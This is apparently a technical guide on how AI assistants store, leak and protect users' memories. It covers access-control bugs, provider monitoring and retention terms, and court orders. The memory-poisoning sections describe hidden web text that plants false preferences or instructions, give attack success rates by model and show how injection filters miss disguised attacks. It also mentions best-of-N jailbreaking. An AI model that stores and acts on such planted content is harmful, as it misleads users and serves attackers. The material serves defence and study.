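An assistant can also bring up sensitive memories when the user hasn't invited it to. *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a low-key Saturday plan "that helps me feel like myself again". One answer suggests sketching and a bike ride, based on the user's hobbies. Another mentions the user's support group and suggests reconnecting with the LGBTQ community. Both answers use true memories related to the request, but the user gave no sign of wanting to discuss the support group or the LGBTQ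 community.

### What the remedies cost

Developers can intervene before the model sees a memory, while the model writes its answer, or before anyone receives that answer. Most of the evidence comes from the tests above. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also ran PersistBench on seven models and compared ways of presenting the same memories.

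| Remedy | Test | Misuse, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve only memories with a similarity above 0.5 | PersistBench, seven models | Leakage: 56.2% to 24.4% | Failure to use a needed memory: 23.3% to 71.3% |
| Have another model select the memories | PersistBench | Leakage: 50% to 31% | Failure to use a needed memory: 19% to 27% |
| Retrieve one memory instead of up to five | MemJoin, A-Mem | Disclosure: 13.9% to 0% | Tasks completed: 20.1% to 13.2% |
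| Group memories by area of life | PersistBench, seven models | Leakage: down 8.8 points | Failure to use a needed memory: 23.3% to 20.7% |
| Tell the model to protect privacy | InferPriv, GPT-6.1 Sol | Attribute guessed: 40.8% to 25.2% | Tasks completed: 95.1% to 94.8% |
| Tell the model to protect privacy | MemJoin, A-Mem | Disclosure: 13.9% to 13.2% | Tasks completed: 20.2% to 20.2% |
| Filter the answer before sending it | MemJoin, A-Mem | Disclosure: 13.9% to 0% | Tasks completed: 20.1% to 27.8% |
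| Supply no history instead of all of it | MemJoin | Disclosure: 22.9% to 0% | Requests refused at least in part: 3.9% to 53.1% |

The percentages show how much each remedy reduces performance, but they come from different tests, so they don't give an exact ranking. Completion in MemJoin was only 18.1% even with the full history, so small differences there mean little.

**Retrieving less** has the most serious drawback of the options in the table. With a stricter similarity threshold of 0.6, Pulipaka and colleagues eliminated leakage and cut sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the models then failed to use a needed memory in 97% of cases. A threshold can also still let the wrong memory through, as it did when the memory about the clinic matched Mira's message to her manager.

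Retrieval can also fail to filter out sensitive material. In Xu and colleagues' test, three memory systems retrieved the main sensitive disclosure in only 23% to 30% of cases. Answers drew on private history about as often when the systems missed that disclosure as when they retrieved it, probably because they had retrieved other sensitive memories instead.

**Separating memories by purpose** interferes less with the use of needed memories if the categories are right. Hannoon and colleagues had a model sort memories under headings such as health, employment and schedule, adding new headings as needed. Leakage fell for all seven models, and they used needed memories slightly more often, but sycophancy stayed near 95%. The method worked better when a memory clearly belonged to one area than when it touched several.

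Headings still leave every memory in the prompt. An app can also keep a separate store for each project or purpose and load only the relevant one. In an experiment that supports this approach, Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of necessary details constant and gradually added inappropriate ones. GPT-5's violations rose steadily while its completeness stayed the same, so removing inappropriate details should reduce leaks with little loss of completeness.

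Separating memories by purpose is difficult. Mira mentioned both her diabetes and the clinic while planning travel, so a single travel store would hold both. The app should treat writing to her manager as a separate purpose and load no travel memories for it. But if she later asked it to arrange a work lunch, she might have to mention her diet again, unless the app kept a copy of that memory for meals at work.

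**Instructions to the model** are easy to add and often effective against explicit disclosure. Xu and colleagues added one sentence asking for restraint, and unprompted use of private history fell to almost nothing in all four models they tested. None of their questions needed the sensitive memory, though, so the result doesn't show whether the sentence would make answers worse when a user does want the memory used. A privacy prompt in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' test cut leaks from 15.8% to 5.1% and also made assistants less likely to withhold secrets from people allowed to know them. With the prompt, however, one model, Kimi K2, leaked more under direct questioning (18.1%, up from 14.6%).

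GPT-5 did less well in CIMemories, where stricter wording reduced violations but led it to omit necessary details. The newer models that Huang and colleagues tested lost very little completeness, which suggests this trade-off has eased. The remaining weaknesses are hints and combined facts. In MemJoin, a more detailed privacy instruction made almost no difference with A-Mem. With MemGPT, it cut disclosure from 11.1% to 5.9%, but refusals rose from 10.0% to 18.8%.

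A developer can also ask the model to judge each memory's relevance before it answers. In OP-Bench, the methods that most reduced needless personal references cut them by up to 20%, but often made the assistant worse, by up to 8.5%, at recalling facts it needed. Asking the model to criticise its own selection preserved recall but reduced needless references by at most 6.7%.

Training can build similar judgment into the model. One paper, whose abstract Schneier reproduces in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026), used 700 invented examples to train models to reason about what to share. The training substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure without harming task performance. When Yang and colleagues tested a model trained this way on MemJoin, it disclosed less than the original model but completed fewer tasks that depended on content. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning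 a model to be helpful can instead make it worse at judging which memories to share, so developers should repeat their privacy tests after any fine-tuning.

**Checking each answer before sending it** worked best in MemJoin. A second model received the answer and information about what the task permitted, and could delete phrases or block the answer. This removed nearly all disclosures with both A-Mem and MemGPT. Task completion also rose, mainly because some tasks required the answer to omit unrelated personal details. Tasks judged on content showed no similar gain. The app has to supply the permissions, which may be difficult for an unusual request, and the extra model call adds cost and delay.

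Mira can also check the draft herself. She would probably notice the word "diabetes", but she might miss a hint that means more to her manager than to her. The app could help by marking any phrase that came from a memory and letting her delete it.

**Temporary chats** avoid the problem by using no memories, but they become less useful the more a request relies on earlier conversations. In MemJoin, many tasks referred to earlier sessions, so the model refused more than half of them at least in part when it had no history. Mira's message to her manager already contains the dates and the request, so a temporary chat would work just as well. For a restaurant search, she would have to say again that she wants sugar-free meals.

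## Keeping users' memories separate and false memories out

A travel app can harm Mira by showing her stored facts to another customer or by acting on a "fact" that a stranger planted, even if it stores sensible facts and uses them tactfully. The first problem usually comes from an ordinary access-control mistake. The second is memory poisoning, where someone gets false or malicious content into a memory store so that it affects later sessions.

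### How a service finds one user's memories

Google's scopes and Amazon's namespaces keep users' memories apart only if the app sends the right identifier with each request. When a company's server calls AgentCore Memory for all its customers, Amazon's service can identify the server but not the customer, according to AWS's *Access AgentCore Memory through a gateway*. If the server copies the user identifier from a field that the phone app sends, anyone who can change that field may be able to read Mira's memories. The server should take the identifier from the login it has just verified.

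Developers can add a second check outside the app's code. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) describes a gateway for memory requests. The gateway reads the user's identity from a signed login token and can refuse any request for another user's data. A bug that put the wrong identifier in a request would then cause an error instead of a leak. But the gateway's rules don't cover batch operations, which create, update or delete several records at once. The developer also has to block direct access to the memory store, or a request could bypass the gateway.

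Google's access rules can limit an account to memories with a particular scope. Google Cloud's *Control access to Memory Bank with IAM Conditions* shows how the wording of a rule changes who gets in:

- A rule that requires an exact scope admits only that scope.
- A rule that accepts any identifier starting with "user" admits both userA and userB. Similarly, a rule meant for `user12` would also admit `user123` if it checked only the beginning.
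- A rule written as an exclusion, such as "anyone except userA", can grant far more than the developer intended, because resources with no scope also satisfy it.

The rules can't limit operations that list or purge memories across several scopes, so an account that needs those operations must have unrestricted access. A policy can name at most 1,500 accounts or groups, so the rules are better suited to employees and software services than to a travel app's customers.

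### How separation fails

**Missing labels** can make a private memory public. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a system that extracted facts from a user's conversation but left the owner field blank. It treated a blank owner as "shared with everyone", so any user could have read those facts. The developers found the bug before it exposed any outside user's data, and fixed it with one line of code that copied the owner from the original conversation. Summaries and merged memories can lose their owner in the same way. It is safer to label shared memories explicitly and reject any memory without an owner.

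**Fetching a memory by its ID** may bypass access checks. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a service that correctly identified each agent but didn't use that identity when the agent requested a memory by ID. The service checked only that the memory belonged to the same customer organisation, so an agent could read another group's records. After a fix on 31 May 2026, none of 36 repeat attempts succeeded.

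Long random IDs are harder to guess, but they can still turn up in logs and links. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for memory operations, therefore checks the owner before every change. It also returns the same error for every refusal, so an attacker can't use error messages to find out which IDs exist.

**Shared stores** can mix up users' preferences even without an attack. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents drew on a pool of experience from many users. One version reserved seven of the ten places for the current user's preferences, but agents still sometimes applied other people's. The paper recommends retrieving preferences only from the current user's own store.

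*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Mudgal and colleagues in which a search of a pooled store returned other users' entries. Dividing the store, filtering by owner, or checking the owner of each result could prevent this.

None of these controls work on **shared accounts**, because the service treats everyone using the login as one person. If Mira's brother books through her account, the app may add his peanut allergy to her profile. He could also ask what the assistant remembers and learn about her diet. The app can give each traveller a separate profile with its own scope, but these are private only if each requires its own login or PIN.

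**Excessive permissions** can expose every memory store at once. Unit 42, the threat research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Amazon's AgentCore starter toolkit gave each agent broad access by default. An attacker who took over one agent could read or alter the memories of every other agent in the same AWS account. Amazon responded that developers should never use these default roles in production, and added a warning to its documentation.

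### Checks for a tester

A tester can start by giving each of two accounts a distinctive invented fact. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) uses a larger version of this method. It gives each invented user nine items of private information, plus facts on subjects that survey respondents considered private to varying degrees. It then searches for all of this information in the text sent to the memory writer, in the user's own store and in other users' stores. Searching all three helps show where a leak began.

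| Check | Correct result |
|---|---|
| As user B, ask about user A's fact, then search B's store for it | The fact appears in neither place |
| Log in as B but put A's identifier in the request | The service refuses |
| As B, try to read, edit, delete and restore A's memory by its ID | The same error as for an ID that doesn't exist |
| Send a blank identifier, then compare `user12` with `user123` | The service refuses the blank one and keeps the other two separate |
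| Process both users' conversations in one batch | Every extracted or merged memory has the right owner |
| As B, try to list, batch-edit and purge memories | B can reach only B's memories |
| As A, ask about A's fact | The assistant recalls it |

The last check is necessary because a service that never returned anything would pass most of the others. Access rules are ordinary code and should give the same result each time, so testing every route to a memory is more useful than repeating one test many times. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends that the live app have alarms for attempts to read across namespaces and for unusually frequent writes by one agent.

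### Why a planted memory lasts

Even if nobody else can open Mira's store, false information can reach it through material the assistant reads for her. Suppose she asks it to compare hotels, and one hotel's web page contains hidden text that causes the app to save "User prefers Corvane Hotels", which she never said. Weeks later, when she plans a trip to another city, the assistant lists a Corvane hotel first.

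In ordinary prompt injection, text in a web page, email or document acts as an instruction to the model. The attack works only while that text is in the model's input. Memory poisoning has to succeed only once, because the app then supplies the false memory to the model in later sessions. The false memory would still affect Mira's recommendations even if the hotel removed the text from its page.

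*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) explains why models trust such memories. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's messages and outside documents as a single sequence of tokens, and can't reliably tell which source a statement came from. Many systems then store whatever the model selects without checking it or recording its origin. When the system later retrieves the memory, "User prefers Corvane Hotels" looks just like "User prefers aisle seats", which Mira actually said.

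Resistance to ordinary prompt injection isn't enough. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that leading agents were still vulnerable to content that persisted between interactions, even when attacks within a single interaction rarely succeeded.

### How often planted memories change what an assistant does

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia et al., 2026) tested agents based on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each of the 1,227 cases had a correct response and one that an attacker wanted. Without planted memories, the agents gave the correct response 94% of the time on average. With planted memories and no defences, they gave the attacker's response in 55% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-4o had the lowest rate and GPT-5 the highest, so a more capable model was not necessarily safer.

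Content that arrived through tools or other agents did more harm than content in the user's own messages. A travel assistant is exposed to this risk because it constantly reads hotel pages, reviews and search results. Memory stores that kept passages intact were the most vulnerable, while those that split text into separate facts were more resistant because splitting diluted the false content.

The researchers chose the cases partly because a system could plausibly store the planted memory, so the results show how effective well-made attacks are, not how often users encounter them.

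In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each stage of an attack separately. They used an automated search to find wording that made assistants store false memories from documents, then tested whether those memories affected a new conversation. The table shows results for assistants that decide what to save. The last column covers later tasks related to the planted memory, counting only cases where that memory was in the model's input.

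| Model | Stored a false preference or belief | Stored a false instruction about actions | Acted on a false instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Claude often refused to store a false instruction, but usually followed one already in its memory. A developer therefore can't assume a model that is careful about storing memories will be equally careful about using them.

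The researchers also estimated how often a complete attack would succeed when a separate program managed the memories. When the later request was related to the planted memory, the estimated success rate was 41% to 74% for preferences and beliefs, and 3% to 66% for actions. When the request was unrelated, the rate was never above 5%. A false hotel preference would therefore be most likely to appear, and would seem most natural, when Mira was choosing a hotel.

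The researchers tried 25 attacks on each of three live products. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the planted memory in 24 cases, and Kimi did in 22. The researchers had chosen attacks that worked in earlier tests, so the results confirm that real products were vulnerable but don't show how often attacks in general would succeed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

The app around the model also affects the risk. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer planted memories when the researchers ran it with instructions and document formatting modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. Marking outside text as untrusted, with a strict reminder not to form memories from it, reduced the rate at which GPT-5.5 stored planted preferences and beliefs from 99.8% to 4.6%. The same method reduced DeepSeek's rate only from 96.2% to 78.8%. Another set of instructions, automatically refined, cut Kimi's rate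 from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% against an attack adapted to the defence.

### What prompt-injection filters miss

Developers may already use a filter that scans outside text for prompt injection. Dash, Ge and colleagues tested four such filters against memory poisoning. Some attacks contained recognisable signs, such as an instruction to remember something, while others looked like ordinary facts or records of past tasks.

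| Filter | Attacks caught | Attacks with recognisable signs caught | Attacks that looked ordinary caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | 23% | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| PIGuard | 38% | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 84% | 43% | 1% |

Even the best filter missed more than half of the attacks that looked ordinary. Retraining or adapting three of the filters for memory poisoning did not solve the problem, and the best of the new versions detected 62% of attacks overall.

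A document scanner in *Hidden in Memory* did much better, scoring above 0.96 for locating planted text. The attacks in that study contained instructions designed to make an assistant save something, which gave the scanner a pattern to find. A false statement about a hotel's payment policy may contain no instruction for a scanner to detect.

The same study of filters compared two agent systems, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Hermes saves memories freely and adds them to every new session. OpenClaw is more selective about what it saves and retrieves memories only when the agent searches for them. Hermes stored the false content in 67% of cases and OpenClaw in 34%. Once stored, the content influenced a later session in 65% of cases with Hermes and 17% with OpenClaw. Combining the two rates for each type of attack, then averaging across types, gives success rates of about 43% for Hermes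 and 5% for OpenClaw. The comparison used only one model, but it suggests that developers can reduce the risk by storing less and retrieving memories only when a task needs them.

### Stopping false memories before the app stores them

The simplest protection is the read-only setting, which Anthropic recommends for any store the agent doesn't need to change. The file system then rejects any attempt to write to the store. That suits the shared visa rules, but Mira's own store has to accept new preferences.

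Mira's app could make her memory store read-only in sessions where the assistant browses hotel sites, and update it in a separate session that receives only what she typed. The assistant could still use her preferences while browsing, but text on a hotel page could not change the store. The app would need to treat text she pastes in the same way as a web page, since she may not have written it.

Developers can also check each memory before storing it. Gao and colleagues compared several defences, and the table shows how often planted memories still produced the attacker's response.

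| Defence | All attacks | One false memory | Content split across memories | Content that waits for a particular task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Favour reliable sources during retrieval | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Check new memories for consistency | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Have a model judge each new memory | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
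| Combine checks on writing and retrieval | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

These defences had little effect on ordinary tasks, where accuracy stayed at about 94%. The consistency check stopped most attacks that used a single false memory but was weaker against the other two types. When an attacker splits the content across several memories, each can look harmless until the model reads them together. A memory that takes effect only during a particular task, such as paying for a booking, may also look harmless when the app stores it. Checking again at retrieval helps because the app can then compare each memory with the current request and the other memories.

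Google Cloud recommends screening the text that goes into Memory Bank with Model Armor, its filtering service, and testing the app with simulated attacks. If an agent can affect outside systems, Google Cloud also advises running the agent's actions in a restricted environment with human review.

### Limiting what a memory can do

Another approach is to record where each memory came from and limit its use accordingly. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a system that labels each item by source: the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. The label depends on the channel through which the item arrived, so text on a web page is labelled as untrusted even if it is written in Mira's name.

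The label also has to stay with the content when it is rewritten. If the assistant summarises an untrusted page in its own words, or a trusted tool processes untrusted text, the result is still untrusted. In Louck's tests, the new system allowed none of the attacks that disguised the source in these ways or used several false sources to support each other. A defence that relied on tracing how one memory led to another allowed 47% of them.

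An untrusted memory can inform an answer, but it can't determine a payment, a change of settings or where the agent sends data. The system allows such an action only if at least two independent trusted sources support the relevant detail, or if the user approves that exact action. Approval of one payment doesn't cover a different recipient or amount.

Louck also reproduced four published attacks on eight models. Without a defence, 38.2% of attempts led to the action the attacker wanted. With the new system, none of 1,152 attempts did, and the agents completed as many harmless tasks as before. When Louck removed the rule that lets trusted sources support an outside fact, attacks still failed, but completion of legitimate tasks in a related test fell from 96% to 77%.

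The result of zero depends on correct labels. If an attacker controls a tool that the system trusts, the tool's output gets the wrong label. Requiring two independent sources limits the damage but does not remove the risk.

The system also does not stop planted memories from biasing answers. The false preference for Corvane Hotels could still put that chain at the top of Mira's list. If she then approved a Corvane booking, her approval would satisfy the security rule, even though the planted memory had influenced her choice. The app could reduce this risk by showing the source beside the recommendation, such as "based on a hotel website you viewed in March", or by using only preferences Mira stated herself.

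### Finding and removing a false memory

If the developer can identify a planted memory, removing it usually corrects the model's responses. When Gao and colleagues removed the planted content from the model's input, between 89% and 96% of the corrupted responses became correct, depending on the type of attack.

Version history can help a developer find when the false memory appeared and restore the earlier text. However, restoring the whole store to an earlier date would also erase everything Mira had legitimately added since. *MemSecBench* (2026) therefore tests whether a repair removes the false memory and keeps the good ones. Old versions may also expire before anyone notices a problem, since a memory about annual travel insurance might not matter for a year. Anthropic lets developers export versions to keep them longer, but this also preserves private information that users may want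 deleted.

AWS suggests adding a cryptographic signature to sensitive memories so that the app can detect changes made outside the normal process. A signature doesn't prove that a memory is true, because the app will also sign a false preference if the assistant saves it through that process.

Users can sometimes spot false memories that automated checks miss. Mira would probably question a notice that read "Saved: User prefers Corvane Hotels". But apps often create memories in the background, so the notice may arrive after she has left the conversation. A second notice when the app uses the memory would give her another chance to correct it.

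### Microsoft's safeguards

Microsoft combines several of these methods in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for email and office documents. Before Copilot saves a memory, classifiers look for prompt injection and remove malicious content. A separate check compares each explicit request to save a memory with what the user was trying to do. If Mira had asked only for a summary of a document, an attempt to save an instruction from that document should fail this check.

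Microsoft applies the same security and compliance rules to stored memories as to other mailbox data, and keeps each customer organisation's data separate. Copilot records memory updates in the organisation's audit logs, where security staff can search for suspicious changes and set up alerts. Microsoft says it aims to trace a memory from its original source to its effect on later answers.

Microsoft advises developers to enforce access limits with ordinary software, because instructions to a model are not a reliable security boundary. It also recommends checking a memory for relevance, age and signs of tampering each time the app retrieves it, even if it was safe when it was stored. Microsoft gives no detection rates for Copilot's checks, so outsiders can't compare them with the defences in MemPoison.

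## Who else can read stored history: misuse monitors, courts and intruders

Access controls keep other customers out of Mira's memories, but they don't stop the provider from reviewing her messages for misuse. A court can order the provider to preserve those messages or hand them over, and an intruder can steal them. Deleting messages as soon as the model has replied largely removes these risks. But the provider can then check only one request at a time, and some attacks and some signs that a user is in danger become clear only over several conversations.

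### What providers look for across conversations

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security professional might ask either question, but together they could point to a planned attack.

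Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation had a 1% chance of success, 300 of them would give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success. A monitor that can compare the requests is much more likely to spot the pattern. Anthropic also looks for stolen login details, which may show up as a change in a customer's normal traffic.

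In their announcements, neither company says how many attacks it has caught this way that single-request checks missed, so outsiders can't tell how much safety the retained data provides. Anthropic expected its retention rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, according to a risk report quoted by Axios. Adopting the rule anyway suggests that the company believes in it, but doesn't show how well it works.

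ChatGPT also uses earlier conversations to recognise a risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier warning signs. A specially trained model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation.

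In OpenAI's tests of risks that emerged over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe-response performance improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so its results don't show how many responses were still unsafe. The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes about a person in distress. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries.

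Monitoring for distress can involve people as well as software. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults nominate a friend, relative or carer. OpenAI may alert that person if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect a serious concern.

OpenAI describes both features as part of ChatGPT, so a developer using its API shouldn't assume that an app has them. A companion app needs similar features more than a travel app does. But the companion app's developer might have decided not to store health information, which would also remove the warning signs. One solution is to keep safety notes in a separate store, delete them after a short period, and never use them to personalise answers.

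### OpenAI's options for API customers

OpenAI's default abuse monitoring logs can contain prompts, replies and the results of automated checks. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days, but can keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Customers who want less monitoring need OpenAI's approval.

| Arrangement | What OpenAI keeps to detect misuse | Can its staff read the content? | Who it applies to |
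|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Prompts, replies and results of automated checks | OpenAI's data guide doesn't rule it out | Customers with no other arrangement |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | No prompts or replies | No | Approved customers |
| Zero data retention | No prompts or replies | No | Approved customers |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The category and severity of each alert, while the customer stores the content | Only if the customer shares it | Approved customers who set up their own storage |
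| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted content on OpenAI's servers | Only if the law requires it | Approved customers, for models that OpenAI specifies |
| Safety Retention | Content that automated checks flag | Yes | Approved customers, for models that OpenAI specifies, to investigate or prevent severe risks |

Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps an image for manual review if an automated check flags it as possible child sexual abuse material.

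Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention exclude the same content from the logs, but Modified Abuse Monitoring still lets an app store responses for later turns, so OpenAI could hold Mira's messages. With either arrangement, the company running the app becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies, and for any moderation and reporting the law requires.

OpenAI can withdraw either arrangement for a particular model and customer, and apply Private Retention or Safety Retention instead, if it gives written notice in advance. OpenAI's data guide limits Safety Retention to cases of severe risk but sets no such condition for Private Retention. It gives no minimum notice period for either. If the travel company has told users that its AI provider keeps nothing, it may have to stop using the model or change its privacy notice.

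Private Safety Processing, described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), is an attempt to detect patterns across requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the text. The customer stores the content, and automated systems check related interactions together. If they detect a risk, OpenAI receives only the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can share the content with OpenAI to appeal. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

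An alert still reveals the category of a suspected offence, which can itself be sensitive. Mira also has no guarantee that nobody will read her messages. If the system flagged one by mistake, someone at the travel company might have to read the conversation to clear it. She might prefer to have it read by a stranger at OpenAI than by someone at a company that also knows her name and home address.

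### How Anthropic's and Google's terms compare

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of conversations with its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists every version of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos from 5 to 5.2. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags something. A tamper-proof log records each access.

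Zero data retention remains available for Anthropic's other models, but Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years under any arrangement. The document is unclear about retention without a special arrangement. It says Anthropic doesn't retain conversation content by default except for Covered Models, but its instructions for changing the setting call 30-day retention "standard". A developer should ask Anthropic which applies.

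In September 2026, Anthropic announced an alternative for businesses that can't accept retention on its servers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system much like Private Safety Processing. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems analyse recent traffic and send any alerts to the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to review the content. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfer.

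While Anthropic is introducing this system, some customers can use Fable with zero data retention for internal business applications, though Anthropic can withdraw this permission. A travel app for the public isn't an internal application, so Mira's developer would probably have to accept the 30 days, wait for the new system or use another Claude model.

Google's terms vary by service, model and contract. The first row below comes from Google's *Abuse monitoring* as it stood in February 2026.

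| Service | What Google logs to detect misuse | Can its staff read the content? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API, outside Google Cloud | All prompts, added context and replies, for 55 days | Yes, if flagged |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts that need investigation after an automated check, for up to 90 days | Yes |
| Google Cloud, Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All prompts and replies, for up to 30 days | Yes, if flagged |

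Google Cloud by default exempts customers with a negotiated contract, called a Master Agreement, from prompt logging for most of Google's own models. A large travel company might therefore be exempt while a start-up using the same model under the standard online terms is not. For the Anthropic and OpenAI models in the last row, a customer can avoid logging only if the model's developer approves zero data retention.

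### The New York Times preservation order

In 2025, a copyright case forced OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's outputs as possible evidence that it reproduced their articles. In January, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused their request to preserve everything, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

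By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without a court order. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered the company to preserve and separate all output logs "that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero data retention agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt, as were API customers using endpoints with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve.

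Setting `store=false` would probably not have exempted the travel company from the order, since OpenAI would still have had copies in its abuse monitoring logs. If Mira had asked to have her chats deleted that June, the company could have erased its own records and told OpenAI to do the same, but OpenAI would have had to keep a copy.

OpenAI challenged the order, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Stein accepted the inference that some users might want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

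The general duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to website domains the publishers had identified, wherever the requests came from.

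In October 2025, OpenAI said it was storing the remaining data separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team could open it. The publishers also sought chats through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must give the other relevant evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* describes an order for 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, which OpenAI opposed on privacy grounds. In March 2026, Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models reproducing copyrighted books and articles.

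Someone who knew Mira's travel dates might recognise her conversations even with her name removed. The preservation order also shows why a developer who promises to delete data within a fixed period should include an exception for legal duties.

### Warrants for chat records

Police can demand chats even when the user isn't involved in a lawsuit. In October 2025, *Forbes* found what it called the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025), a Homeland Security agent was chatting undercover with the administrator of several child abuse websites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and described particular prompts and replies. The government then sought OpenAI's records to help identify the administrator.

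The prompts seem to have been unrelated to the alleged crimes, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*. An ordinary request can therefore become evidence if it is distinctive enough to link a person to an account. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) identifies the case as *U.S. v. Hoehner*. Diggs, a former federal prosecutor, expects many more warrants like the one in this case.

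How US law protects these records is unsettled. The Stored Communications Act sets rules for when companies may or must give customers' communications to the government. An agent cited the Act's provisions in an affidavit for a warrant, and Stanford CIS (2026) took this as a sign that the government regards ChatGPT prompts and replies as communications covered by the Act.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts government searches, might also apply. Under an exception called the third-party doctrine, people can lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In 2026, the law firm Perkins Coie described the amendment's application to chatbot conversations as an open question. Panellists at a privacy conference that year argued that the exception shouldn't apply and that police should generally need a warrant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation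 (EFF), a digital rights group, takes the same view and compares prompts to letters, emails and search queries.

OpenAI (2025) requires valid legal process before it gives user data to US authorities, except in emergencies. Authorities typically use a search warrant to request content, while a subpoena can be enough for details such as a name or payment record. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* lists 75 requests for content and 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025. These figures exclude national security requests, which companies have to report separately.

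The travel company could also receive a demand directly. It has Mira's name, bookings and payment details, whereas the model provider may have only the text of her requests. Zero data retention at the provider would not protect the company's own copy.

### Chats that became public

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone could open over the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys.

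In March 2023, a bug in an open-source library let some users of OpenAI's ChatGPT see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed payment details for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. Encrypting the stored chats would not have prevented the leak, because the service itself decrypted the data and sent it to the wrong person.

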